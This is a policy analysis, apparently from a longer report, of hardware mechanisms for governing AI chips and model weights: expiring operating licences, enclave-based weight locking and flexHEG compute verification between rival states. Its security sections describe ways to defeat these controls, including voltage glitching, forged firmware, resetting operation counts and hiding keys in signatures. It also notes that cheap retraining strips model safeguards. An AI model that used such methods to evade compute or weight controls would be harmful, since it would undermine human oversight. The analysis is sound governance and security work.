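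Joint signing protects well against theft, but it also determines who can stop the chips. When *k* of *n* parties must sign a licence, a thief needs *k* keys, and *n* − *k* + 1 parties must refuse before a chip stops. For a fixed number of parties, requiring more signatures therefore makes licences harder to forge but lets fewer parties stop the chips. If any three of five parties can issue a licence, a thief needs three keys, and three parties must refuse to stop a chip. If all five must sign, a thief needs five keys, but any one party can stop every chip by refusing. If one signature is enough, no party can stop a chip alone, but one stolen key can keep every smuggled chip running.

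Ansari mentions proposals that would require several countries to agree before anyone disables a chip. With an expiring licence, this means that each country must be able to renew it alone, which gives the weakest protection against theft. Requiring three of five parties to sign each renewal is a reasonable compromise, and is less vulnerable to outages than requiring all five. If each party were unavailable 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, requiring all five signatures would block renewals for about 18 days a year, while requiring three would block them for about five minutes. An attack on all five parties at once would remove much of that advantage.

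Joint signing has a further gap in the firmware version. The chip maker signs the firmware with its own key, so a dishonest employee with access to that key could release firmware that never checks for licences, even if all five regulators were careful. In the embedded design, an insider would have to alter the chip itself before manufacture. Petrie would look for such changes by taking apart a sample of finished chips and comparing them with the approved design.

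### Disabling a chip by doing nothing

Police who want to open a phone must first persuade a judge to issue a warrant, whereas operating licences put the burden on the chip's owner, who must keep obtaining approval. If the issuer does nothing, the chip stops working. A government could therefore disable a company's chips by letting their licences expire, without a court order or even a decision that anyone could appeal.

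This fits poorly with Carnegie's authorization principle, which requires legal process first. A law could fix much of the problem by requiring the issuer to renew every licence unless a judge or an independent tribunal orders otherwise. Expiring licences also leave time for a hearing before most of the harm occurs, because the chips keep running for an average of 45 days after a refusal.

The law (Q6) is unsettled on several points. The US Constitution forbids the federal government to take property without due process, but it is unclear whether refusing to renew a chip's licence would count as taking the chip. Foreign companies that run exported chips abroad probably could not rely on that protection. If Congress made licences part of export-control law, refusals would probably be exempt from most ordinary court review, as other decisions under that law are. The Chip Security Act would not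 settle these questions, because its June text does not direct officials to require a kill switch.

Q3, on rights, also covers people nobody suspects of wrongdoing. One data centre may serve thousands of customers, and disabling its chips because of the conduct of one customer or the owner would cut off all of them. A tribunal should therefore have to consider less drastic measures, such as ordering the data centre to stop serving that customer.

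### Grounds that can widen

To meet Carnegie's limitation principle, a law might allow officials to refuse a licence only for theft, proven diversion or a false application.

The chip cannot limit the issuer's grounds for giving or refusing a signature, because it checks only whether the signature is valid. Once the mechanism is in place, a government could add new grounds for refusal without changing any hardware. CNAS presents this flexibility as a benefit because governments could respond quickly to new threats, but critics see it as the main danger. The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) warned that operators could lose their chips for unauthorised uses or for refusing to report what they were doing.

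Some proposals already go well beyond smuggling. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes using licences as part of a worldwide "pause button" for training runs above a set size. Whatever the merits of a pause, it would affect companies that had obtained their chips legally and broken no export rule. A law written for stolen chips should not authorise a pause without a new vote.

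Export rules can also change quickly. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the Commerce Department filed its latest rule on November 16, 2026, and it took effect on November 19. Among other things, it restricted data centres that serve Chinese companies. With operating licences, officials could enforce such a change within one licence period on machines that customers had already bought. Legal limits would therefore work only if they were set by statute, which the department cannot amend by itself.

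### Repressive regimes and allied buyers

The government in Carnegie's repressive-regime use case would get no data from an operating licence. It could still silence people by refusing licences, for example to stop the servers of a newspaper or an opposition group.

Operating licences add little to a regime's power over chips on its own territory, since it can already cut off the electricity or send the police. Refusing to renew a licence would attract less attention, though, and officials could blame it on a paperwork problem. Licences add more power abroad, because a government that controls the signing key can stop a data centre in a country where it has no police. Joint signing would give that power to every government whose signature is required.

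Allied buyers have reason to worry about a remote off-switch even if they trust the current US government, because a later one would inherit the key. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites Lennart Heim's observation that an off-switch could deter even allies from using such chips. Ansari considers the objection to such concentrated power political rather than technical, and rates remote disablement as speculative for that reason. Joint signing would reassure allies only if they were among the signers and the United States could not block licence renewals on its own.

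A narrower scheme would avoid much of the problem. CNAS suggests starting with firmware licences on planned exports to places with a high risk of diversion, and tying them to the terms of the export licence. Buyers would know the conditions before they paid, and chips elsewhere would not depend on the licensing service. If the scheme covered 100,000 chips instead of a million, a nine-day outage would stop 10,000 of them. But the weaker version would go to the places where people have the most reason to attack it. Even so, the narrower scheme is easier to justify than licences for every AI chip, because the burden falls where smuggling is most likely.

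### What auditors could see

On Q8 (oversight), operating licences have an important advantage over wiretaps because an owner notices at once when a chip stops, while people may never learn that someone has listened to their calls. Wrongful refusals would produce complaints, which an auditor could compare with the issuer's records. The issuer should have to log every refusal with its legal grounds and tell the owner the reason. These requirements would also meet most of Carnegie's auditability principle.

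Chips that run when they should not are much harder to find. A forged licence passes the chip's checks, and a smuggler has no reason to report it. Auditors could detect forgeries by inspecting chips and checking their licences against the issuer's log, but they are least likely to reach smuggled chips. The theft of a signing key could go unnoticed for years. An issuer that counted only complaints would hear about mistakes against honest owners but miss the forged licences.

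## Model weights locked to authorised chips

A lock on model weights controls which chips can run a particular AI model, whereas an operating licence controls whether a chip runs at all. The weights are encrypted, and only approved chips can get the key. How closely this resembles key escrow depends on who holds that key. The comparisons with encryption policy below again apply the two frameworks and are not published findings.

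### Why the theft of weights is permanent

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, says the largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights. If each weight takes two bytes, a trillion take up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive.

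Anyone who copies that file can run the model where the developer can't monitor it or shut it off. They can also remove its safeguards with slight retraining. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 2024 experiment in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, compromised a model's safety training.

Ordinary encryption protects model weights in storage but not in use, because a chip needs the unencrypted numbers to calculate. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider them too immature for AI models. The practical alternative is confidential computing, in which the hardware isolates an area, called an enclave, that even the machine's operating system cannot read. The weights are readable only inside the enclave.

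### From training to release

A developer that wants to lock a model would proceed roughly as follows:

1. It trains the model. This normally leaves readable weights on its own servers, which it can destroy once it has an encrypted copy. It could also train inside an enclave, so that no readable copy ever exists outside.
2. It encrypts the finished weights. It can then store the file on ordinary servers or send it to a customer.
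3. On the machine that will run the model, an enclave starts up and creates a temporary pair of keys. It sends an attestation to the developer's key service, covering both its software and the temporary public key.
4. The key service checks the attestation against its list of approved hardware and software. If they match, it encrypts the key to the weights with the temporary public key, so that only this enclave can read the reply.
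5. The enclave decrypts the weights and runs the model. Its software must have no way of sending the weights out.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says that enclaves could in principle be used throughout a model's life cycle but are easier to use for running a finished model than for training one.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a more rigid version, in which the developer encrypts the weights for a fixed set of chips. This would make it much easier to know where the model is running. But unless the chips were hardened, someone with physical access could probably extract a private key from one of them and decrypt the weights.

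### Developer-held keys and regulator-held keys

In commercial systems, the developer owns the weights and usually keeps the keys, while the customer has the machine. Disk encryption on a work laptop is similar, because the employer owns the files and its IT department holds a recovery key, while the employee carries the machine. In both cases, the owner of the information chooses the arrangement and benefits from it, unlike the buyers of Clipper phones.

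Al Ramiah and colleagues propose giving the keys to a public body instead. Chips would encrypt weights during training by default, and a regulator, a treaty organisation or a group of safety evaluators would decide when to release a decryption key. A laboratory could train and test its model but would need permission to deploy it outside approved machines. Governments would require these chips for large or risky training runs.

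Model locking of this kind is much closer to mandated key escrow, because the law gives a key to a third party that the owner did not choose. It is stricter than Clipper in one respect, because a developer must wait for the public body to act, as it would with an operating licence, whereas Clipper's users could make calls without anyone's permission.

A government can also require a lock without holding any keys. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a US export rule of January 2025 that would have required some foreign data centres to make the weights of controlled models accessible only through a narrow interface. The government withdrew the rule in May 2025. Such a rule could provide much of the protection against theft without creating a government store of keys, but it would not let officials decide which models developers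 release.

### One stolen key, one model or all of them

Carnegie's specificity principle was written for individual phones and needs rewording for model weights, because every copy of a model contains the same weights. A developer can encrypt each customer's copy with a different key, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against using one key for too many copies. But a thief who decrypts a single copy has the whole model. Evaluators should count how many models a breach exposes rather than how many machines.

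| What a thief obtains | Exposed if each developer holds its own keys | Exposed if one public body holds all the keys |
|---|---|---|
| The key to one model | That model | That model |
| The private key of one approved chip | Every model approved for that chip | Every model approved for that chip |
| Control of the key service | That developer's models | Every developer's models |
| The chip maker's key for certifying attestations | Every model whose key service trusts that maker's chips | Every model, if the body trusts that maker's chips |

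In each case the thief also needs the encrypted weights, but developers may guard those less carefully than the keys. A thief could steal them now and wait for a chance to get the key.

A developer can come close to meeting the specificity principle by using a separate key for each model. A public body that holds all the keys in one central store fails the principle outright, because a single break-in could expose the models of every competing laboratory. Under either arrangement, the chip maker's certifying key would be nearly a master key, so even separate model keys do not fully meet the principle.

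On Q2, security, the developer's own lock improves on the status quo. Without it, anyone who controls the server can read the weights. But the lock also adds a key-management service that attackers can target. For example, if the keys are in the developer's account with a cloud company, an intruder who takes over that account can rewrite the access rules and decrypt the model.

Giving the keys to a public body makes this problem worse. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if anyone other than the model's owner runs the key service and only software rules restrain them, they could decrypt any weights they obtained. The warning is mainly about cloud companies, but it applies equally to a regulator. For the most dangerous models, the guide follows RAND's advice that the key should be created inside the enclave and never leave it, which means a regulator cannot hold a copy.

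Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that several parties might have to authorise a release jointly. A safer version would require both the developer's key and a signed approval from the public body. Someone who stole only the body's signing key could then approve a release but not read any weights.

### What companies offered by late 2026

Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU with confidential computing, according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026). *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100 encrypts traffic between the main processor and the GPU, but not the GPU's own memory or the direct links between GPUs. This is a serious limitation for large models, which developers spread across many chips. The next generation, Blackwell, protects weights and user data both in GPU memory and on the links, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell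 GPUs* (2026).

Outsiders still struggle to check such protections. Nvidia's system is proprietary, highly complex and hard to inspect, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) had to reconstruct how it works in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. They reported their security findings to Nvidia. A developer that relies on these chips trusts Nvidia much as Clipper's buyers had to trust a secret algorithm.

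Some developers now trust confidential computing enough to let their best models run outside their own buildings. In April 2026, the cloud company Cirrascale announced that it would offer Google's Gemini on a single Dell server with eight Nvidia GPUs, which customers could keep on their own premises and disconnect from the internet. Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, says in VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) that the weights exist only in memory that empties when the power goes off. He also says that if anyone tampers with the server, it shuts down and has to go back to one of the companies involved. These are a seller's claims, and they don't establish how the server would fare against a well-funded intelligence service.

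On December 2, 2026, Amazon and Anthropic announced that customers could run Claude models in their own data centres, on equipment that Amazon operates. Wheatley (2026) reports in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* that Amazon's Nitro v7 hardware prevents both companies from reading customers' data. OpenAI's models are also becoming available this way, according to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026).

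Tools designed specifically to control the release of weight keys are at an earlier stage. In September 2026, the company OPAQUE published the Weight Custody Manifest, a standard that lets developers specify which hardware and software may receive a key. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. But Pogorelec (2026) explains in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the public test suite uses made-up evidence and skips the GPU's cryptographic check. Like other attestation schemes, the standard fails if an attacker has extracted a chip's key.

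Chips that encrypt weights by default during training, with a public body holding the keys, are still only a proposal. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that the technology will take one to five years. Petrie and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a guarantee processor, a separate secure processor that could restrict a model to named devices. They expect that very high physical security could take several years to achieve and that early versions may be weaker.

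### Customers, laboratories and permission to publish

On Q3, rights, a developer's lock can protect customers as well as the developer, because the enclave that protects the weights can also hide customers' questions and the model's answers. The Canadian company Cohere sells such a service, in which even Cohere is not supposed to see customers' data. Cohere's *Security Model* lists the remaining risks, including physical probing of the chips and outsiders observing the timing and size of messages.

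Customers become dependent on the developer, which can refuse to release a key. Nvidia describes attestation as typically a one-time check at startup, so a model that is already running would probably keep running after a refusal until the next restart. A refusal could disrupt a customer's business, but it would not expose anyone's data.

Regulator-held keys raise a different question about rights, because the regulator could stop a laboratory from publishing or selling a model but would not need to read anyone's conversations. The law would need to limit refusals in the same way as for operating licences, and set a deadline for decisions.

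Model locking also restricts some users more than others. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that it does not prevent misuse by the laboratory that trained the model. A large company could therefore use a powerful model internally while university researchers waited for permission to run it on their own machines. Regulators would need other powers to control internal use.

### Open weights as a limit on effectiveness

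Many developers publish their weights for anyone to download. *The Open-Weight Paradox* reports that by 2025 the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and that free tools can run compressed versions of them on consumer hardware. A lock has no effect on these files, just as a duty on phone makers has no effect on encryption software that doesn't comply with it.

How much this matters for Q1 depends on what the lock is for. A developer that wants to protect its own model from theft can succeed even if its competitors publish theirs. A public body that wants to stop anyone from using a dangerous capability without approval has a much harder task, because people could get that capability from a single comparable open model. Regulator-held keys would therefore work only while the locked models could do dangerous things that open ones could not.

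*The Open-Weight Paradox* concludes that governments should move control of open-weight models to the hardware, because weights "resemble encryption more than centrifuges", the machines that enrich uranium. Export controls have worked reasonably well on physical equipment, which officials can trace, but they failed on encryption software in the 1990s because people could copy it, as they can copy weights. The paper's initial rules would have chips record large training runs, tie the most capable models to approved machines, and check in periodically with an authority.

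The comparison is right about copying. Hardware is also a better point of control for AI than it was for encryption, because any phone can run an encryption app, while the largest models need expensive chips. But hardware control doesn't solve the problem of weights that are already public. The paper accepts that older chips would remain outside the system for years, and its own evidence about consumer hardware suggests that smaller models would also be outside it. To block a model that is already public, chips would have to detect it by examining whatever their owners ran, which would do much worse on Q3 than a lock on a single model. The paper's starting rules do not require this.

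Petrie and colleagues make the narrower claim that if developers trained a leading model entirely on chips with guarantee processors, those chips could prevent the model from ever leaving them in readable form. They accept that this would apply only to the most computing-intensive models, and that determined groups would always find some chips without guarantee processors.

Researchers are also trying to build the lock into the model itself. *LLA* (2025) describes weights that a developer could publish in full but that would work properly only on a chip with the right key. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) warns that even modest retraining can overwrite the protection in existing schemes of this kind. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* describes how the company Taalas builds chips with one model permanently in the silicon, so there is no separate weights file on the customer's machine.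 None of these designs restricts a model that its developer wants everyone to be able to run.

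## Chip-based verification between rival states

Location checks, operating licences and mandatory model locks all depend on a government that can set conditions for a buyer or a company. Rival states cannot set such conditions for each other, so they need an agreement that each can check. Suppose two states agree not to train any AI model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations (the additions and multiplications that make up training). At 40 percent of their top speed, 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would take about 290 days to reach that limit.

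Each state must show that its declared models are below the limit and that it has trained no undeclared model above the limit. Handing over complete training records would provide much of the proof, but it would also give the rival the models. Harack, Trager and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff in *Verification for International AI Governance*, and consider it the central political challenge for some AI agreements. Supporters of chip-based verification hope that hardware could confirm compliance and reveal nothing else.

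The judgements below that use the National Academies and Carnegie questions adapt them to treaties, and are not published findings.

### Counting operations inside a sealed enclosure

The most detailed proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, from Petrie and colleagues. A sealed enclosure holds the AI chip and a guarantee processor, and everything that enters or leaves the chip passes through that processor. If sensors in the enclosure detect an attempt to break in, the device erases its secret keys. It could also destroy the chip by blowing thousands of tiny fuses.

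Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain how such devices could count the operations behind a model:

1. The operator switches the chips off and on again, which clears their memory. Each guarantee processor starts a new count at zero.
2. While a chip works, its guarantee processor counts the operations.
3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the guarantee processor attaches a log. The log lists every chip that contributed to the data, with that chip's count so far.
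4. The receiving processor merges this log with its own. If both logs list the same chip, it keeps the higher count.
5. At the end of training, a guarantee processor adds up the log for the finished weights and compares the total with the limit in its rule set.
6. It signs a short statement that the model took fewer than 10<sup>27</sup> operations. The owner passes this to the other state, which checks the signature.
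7. If the states later change the limit, they sign a new rule set, and each guarantee processor checks their signatures before installing it.

The log prevents double counting. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. With a single running total, chip A would add the 3,000 it received to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. The log gives the true figure of 3,000. A log for a million chips would take up only about 30 megabytes.

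Data from outside is a weak point because a developer could stop just below the limit, save the half-trained model, and load it into a new run disguised as training data, restarting the count at zero. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could inspect incoming data, or that guarantee processors could accept only data that had existed for, say, three months. Under the three-month rule, a developer who wanted ten times the limit would need ten runs separated by nine waits, which add up to more than two years.

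The rule set can either verify compliance with the limit or enforce it. With verification only, a state can exceed the limit but cannot then get a signed statement that it complied. With enforcement, the guarantee processor stops the training run at the limit, whatever the owner wants.

The enclosure is awkward to use in a data centre. A leading AI chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure or carry heat across its wall. Chips also break down often. Petrie and Aarne note that Meta's training run for Llama 3, on 16,000 H100s, had 466 interruptions in 54 days, mostly because of faulty hardware. Each repair that requires opening an enclosure gives the owner a chance to tamper with it.

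### Accounting for the rest of the chips

A signed statement covers only one model. A state that wants to show it has no secret model above the limit must account for nearly all of its chips' working time, leaving too little for a hidden training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this method compute accounting.

The records would have to be nearly complete. A training run at the limit takes about 29 million chip-days on H100s. A state with a million of these chips has 365 million chip-days a year, so it must account for more than 92 percent of them to rule out a secret run of that size within a year. If it accounts for 95 percent, the gap is too small for a secret run in the first year but large enough after about 19 months. Inspectors would have to resolve old gaps as well as check new records.

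Chips without guarantee processors make verification harder. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose a census of existing AI chips, which they expect to find most of the chips because a few large companies own them. They cite an Epoch AI estimate that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips grows about 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, chips already in use would provide only 8 percent of the total after three years. But those chips would still have the same computing power, so they could be used to break a fixed limit just as easily as they can now.

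A state could also claim that some of its chips were lost or broken. If it secretly kept 20,000 H100s that it had written off, it could reach the limit in about four years. Aarne and Petrie propose that owners send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. This seems essential.

A much simpler check would reduce the number of chips that need detailed accounting. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests grouping chips that only run finished models, for example in sets of 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry a model's written answers but not the much larger amount of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. The chips could still write training text for another model, so the states would have to decide whether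 that work counts towards the limit.

### Six approaches to verification

FlexHEG is one of several options in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which sets out six approaches that states could combine. The methods are meant to work even against a state determined to hide a violation, and the study covers only activities that use thousands of AI chips for months.

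| Approach | How it could check the compute limit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Each chip logs traces of its own work for confidential analysis | States may not trust the supplier, and may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Separate devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chip |
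| Analog sensors | Meters estimate the total work from signs such as power use, and trusted computers re-run samples of the declared work | Technical problems remain, and the states need computers that both trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie without getting caught |
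| National intelligence | Each state spies on the other's AI activities | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues class flexHEG as a network tap, although some versions would put the guarantee processor on the AI chip itself.

They think security features in chips could eventually give the most precise results, because no other method records as much of a chip's work. But they describe the current security challenges as severe. A state may have to rely on chips from a supplier it distrusts, and there is no established way to compare a scan of a finished chip with its published design. Analysts also need a reliable way to work out what a program does when its author has disguised it.

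Harack and colleagues add that nobody can check the whole structure of a leading-edge chip without destroying it. Inspectors can therefore examine a sample of chips, but not the ones that will be used. Attacks on existing protections are also well known. Petrie and Aarne describe one in which the attacker replaces a device's firmware, then disturbs the voltage just as the device checks the firmware's signature. If the device has no special protection, the false firmware can pass the check.

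Separate monitoring devices avoid some of these problems. They do not need to be as fast as an AI chip, so older factories can make them to simpler designs, and rival states could supervise production together. Harack and colleagues think that states might design and install such devices within months, but that they could not verify rules on data-centre computing today and might need five years of serious effort before they could. Both estimates can be right if the devices are quick to make and most of the five years goes into proving that a hostile state cannot fool them.

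On Q1, effectiveness, hardware methods do poorly for an agreement that states need soon. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG devices ready for large-scale use by 2027, but Ansari found in April 2026 that the hardware most needed for treaties was also the least mature. Petrie and Aarne estimate that if chip makers built guarantee processors into their designs, the new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace other chips in leading AI development. Until then, states would have to rely mostly on inspections, informants and spies, as they have in arms control.

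### The value of redundancy

Baker and colleagues want the six approaches to be largely independent, so that a full version of any one could verify compliance alone and the others would catch violations it missed. If each approach had a 50 percent chance of missing a violation and they failed independently, all six would miss it less than 2 percent of the time.

Some of the six verification methods would probably fail together. A state that frightened its staff into silence would defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews, and a flaw in shared software could disable all three hardware methods. If the methods in each group fail together, the six provide only three independent chances of detection and would miss a violation about 12 percent of the time. This is still much better than relying on one method, but states should care more about whether the methods share suppliers, software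 and staff than about how many they have.

More checks also produce more false alarms. If each of six approaches gave a false alarm in 5 percent of years, at least one would do so in about a quarter of years. The states would need to agree in advance how to investigate alarms, because a false one could end an agreement between rivals.

### Keeping the inspected models secret

A flexHEG statement that a model is below the limit reveals almost nothing about the model. Re-running samples of the work is more intrusive. Harack and colleagues propose doing this in a neutral data centre that both states build and guard:

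1. Hardware in the inspected state's data centre records a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes what the data was without revealing it.
2. The state later brings the real data to the neutral data centre.
3. Computers there confirm that the data matches the commitment, and run the agreed tests on it.
4. Only the results leave the building.

This building is a serious weakness on Q2, security. Re-running even one step of training normally requires all the model's weights at that moment, so testing a smaller sample does not make a theft less damaging. As with Clipper's key stores, one break-in could expose everything inside, in this case models from both states. Erasing each model after its test would help, but both states would have to trust that the models had been erased.

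The guarantee processor poses a different risk because it can read everything its chip does. A short signed statement is far too small to carry a model's weights, but an encryption key may be only 256 bits long. A corrupted processor might hide such a key in the random-looking parts of its signatures, a few bits at a time. The rival would then need only a copy of the encrypted weights to decrypt them.

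FlexHEG still does better on Q2 than key escrow, because its normal output contains no private data and the owner can inspect and hold back each message. It does worse than a location check, which never needs to read what the chip is processing. A fault or a saboteur could also trigger the self-destruct feature and ruin working chips. A verification-only agreement does not need this feature, because inspectors only need to see that someone has opened an enclosure.

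### A supply chain with a rival in it

In a treaty between rivals, the hostile government in Carnegie's supply-chain use case may even help write the specification. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state could steer the design towards an enclosure that a particular laser attack can defeat. The state that holds the device is also a much stronger opponent than a phone thief, because it has laboratories, hundreds of specialists and years of access to the device, and its own police will not intervene.

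The inspecting state worries that the owner will alter the chip, while the owner worries that the maker has built in a way to spy on the owner or switch the chip off, as China's regulator alleged about the H20. The design therefore has to satisfy both states, whereas the design of an exceptional access system did not need the suspect's approval.

Supporters of flexHEG propose letting both states inspect everything. The designs would be open, and engineers from each side would have to justify every choice. Inspectors from both sides would watch production, and laboratories would take apart a random sample of finished devices. Aarne and Petrie suggest sampling one device in a thousand. The table shows how likely this is to catch a state that has altered some devices, assuming the laboratory always recognises an altered one, and how long the altered devices alone would take to reach the compute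 limit at H100 speed.

| Altered devices | Chance that the sample includes at least one | Time for them to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 percent | 7,900 years |
| 1,000 | 63 percent | 79 years |
| 5,000 | 99 percent | 16 years |
| 100,000 | Almost certain | 290 days |

Sampling therefore works very well against a state that needs many altered devices. Aarne and Petrie assume that breaking a rule on training would require many, but the counting method may allow an exception. Because chips accept each other's logs, one altered device might pass on a half-trained model with a false count near zero. A developer could then chain together several runs, each below the limit, and sampling would probably miss the one altered device.

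Re-running part of the declared work could catch this trick. A new model normally starts from random weights, and re-running the opening steps of the second run would show that it started from trained ones. Power meters would not detect the trick, because the data centre would be doing about as much work as it had declared. This is a good reason to combine approaches, provided at least one of them checks the content of the work.

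The exception also matters for Carnegie's specificity principle, under which breaking into one device should not affect others. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge a related problem. To save time, each guarantee processor would encrypt everything it sends with one temporary key, shared with all its recipients. Someone who broke into one device could therefore read everything sent by the devices that send data to it, and could imitate those devices. Periodic signatures with each sender's private key would make imitation harder, but the attacker could still read the data. As described, flexHEG does not fully meet the principle.

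Sampling also cannot find a flaw in the design, because every device would match the blueprint. For states that still distrust the design after reviewing it, Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two guarantee processors in each enclosure, one from each state. Messages would leave only if both processors produced the same output. This would make it much harder for either state to fake a result or smuggle out a key. But either processor could stop the chip by producing a different output, so each state might be able to shut down the other's data centres. The states would still need to trust the enclosure and the part that compares the outputs.

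### Updates that change what the hardware checks

The states would soon have to update the rules. Better algorithms let developers get the same capabilities from fewer operations, so a fixed limit of 10<sup>27</sup> operations would allow more powerful models each year. Engineers would also find security flaws. Fixing either problem would require new firmware on devices already in use.

A firmware update could also turn a narrow check into a broad one. The guarantee processor already has access to all of its chip's work, so an update could make it report what data a company trained on, block a particular training method or require a licence for every run. An update could not expand a location check as far, because that check doesn't collect information about the chip's work.

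David Dalrymple, who originated the flexHEG idea, wanted permanent limits on future rules to prevent this. Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, concluded that early versions most likely could not have them. Engineers would need to define terms such as "backdoor" precisely enough for a device to recognise one, then put the definition in a layer of firmware that nobody could ever correct.

The main alternative is joint control, under which a device accepts new rules only if every major state in the agreement has signed them, so any one of those states could veto a wider check. This protects the two governments from each other, but it doesn't protect companies or citizens when both governments want the wider check.

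Joint control also creates a problem when the states disagree. To make sure everyone uses the latest rules, Aarne and Petrie would have each version expire, perhaps after three months. If one state refused to sign the next version, all the chips would stop. A state that had secretly broken the controls on its own chips could deliberately refuse to sign and disable only its rival's chips.

Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some fraction of the states extend the old rules without agreeing on new ones. With several states, that fraction could be a majority, but two states can only require one signature or both. If both must sign, either can still stop the chips by refusing. If one is enough, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for some of its data centres. Devices could report which version they run, but that would not help with chips the state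 claimed to have lost.

The Carnegie group set aside access through software updates because suspicious users might stop installing them. States have the same reason to refuse a rival's updates, but refusing would leave flaws unrepaired. If the devices force states to install the updates, their data centres depend on updates signed by the rival.

States are better placed than phone owners to check an update. They can pay experts to read the code, build the firmware from it themselves, and insist that every device gets an identical file. These checks would rule out a secret version for one target, which people worry about with police updates. But the experts could still miss a flaw that a rival's intelligence agency has carefully hidden.

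Petrie and colleagues think the best way to preserve the original aim is to use flexHEG for verification, without forced updates. A state that declined new rules could keep using its chips but couldn't certify that it followed those rules. For a compute limit between two rivals, this seems clearly better than enforcement. The treaty should also require a new agreement for any new kind of check, because a device can verify who signed an update but not whether the update is a repair or a change of purpose. A slow cable between groups of chips has an advantage here because no update can make it read anyone's data.

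### Oversight without a shared court

Courts can oversee police access to phones, but rival states would not accept each other's judges. An international inspectorate could report violations, but a powerful state could ignore its reports. The main penalty for cheating is therefore that the other state leaves the agreement.

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask when this penalty is enough. Set the value of keeping the agreement at 1. Let *W* be the value of winning an AI race, *c* the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and *p* the chance that the first state to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe. Losing the race and catastrophe both count as 0. Cheating then does not pay as long as

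*W* × (1 − *c*) × *p* < 1.

If a state values winning at 1.5 and puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent, it should comply unless cheating first would give it more than a 74 percent chance of winning. If it values winning at 2, the threshold falls to 56 percent. Two evenly matched states each start near 50 percent, so at that threshold even a small head start could tempt one of them to cheat. Fast detection therefore matters a great deal, because it limits the head start. But verification can do little to deter a government that values victory very highly or thinks catastrophe unlikely.

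Aarne and Petrie expect verification-only agreements to be more stable than enforcing ones because one state can respond immediately if the other cheats. Under an enforcing agreement, the honest state's own chips would continue to restrict it.

The hardest part of oversight (Q8) is noticing that the hardware no longer works as intended, because a state that had defeated it would keep producing valid statements. Aarne and Petrie suggest inviting outside groups, including intelligence agencies, to attack the production process and rewarding those that succeed. Independent researchers might well respond, but an intelligence agency that found a serious flaw would often have more reason to keep it secret for its own government than to report it.

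Physical inspection is probably more dependable. Petrie and Aarne think states can likely break into the best enclosures available today, though nobody knows the cost per device. Ansari argues that enclosures should have to reveal tampering, as in international nuclear inspections, rather than resist it perfectly. That standard suits a compute limit, as long as inspectors can choose devices at random and visit at short notice. It is less suitable for protecting a model's weights, because inspectors might find the broken seal only after someone had stolen them.

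FlexHEG can meet much of Carnegie's auditability principle, since a chip's owner sees each statement before it is sent and can keep a copy. But the owner is usually a company, and its own government could order it to answer the other state's questions and keep those questions secret. The treaty would have to give companies a record of each request and somewhere to complain, such as a domestic court. Baker and colleagues also recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

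### Countries outside the agreement

Q7 concerns international effects. A developer could avoid the limit by training a model in a third country. The two states could apply the limit to their own companies wherever they operate, but checking compliance would require the host country's help. A state that makes its own chips could also leave the agreement gradually by producing new ones without guarantee processors. For this reason, Aarne and Petrie would have inspectors watch chip factories, which would require every country with an advanced factory to cooperate.

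Other countries could benefit. Like supporters of location checks, Baker and colleagues expect that verification could replace some export bans on whole countries.

The countries that buy these chips might have little control over the rules. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could share one signature as a bloc. They also considered letting a large majority of states approve updates, but they expect major powers to insist on a veto, because the other states could write rules that slowed down one country's chips. A small country outvoted by the rest of its bloc would have no veto against such rules. Without a shared signature, it would be buying chips whose rules two foreign governments could change.

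## Which criteria carry over and what AI adds

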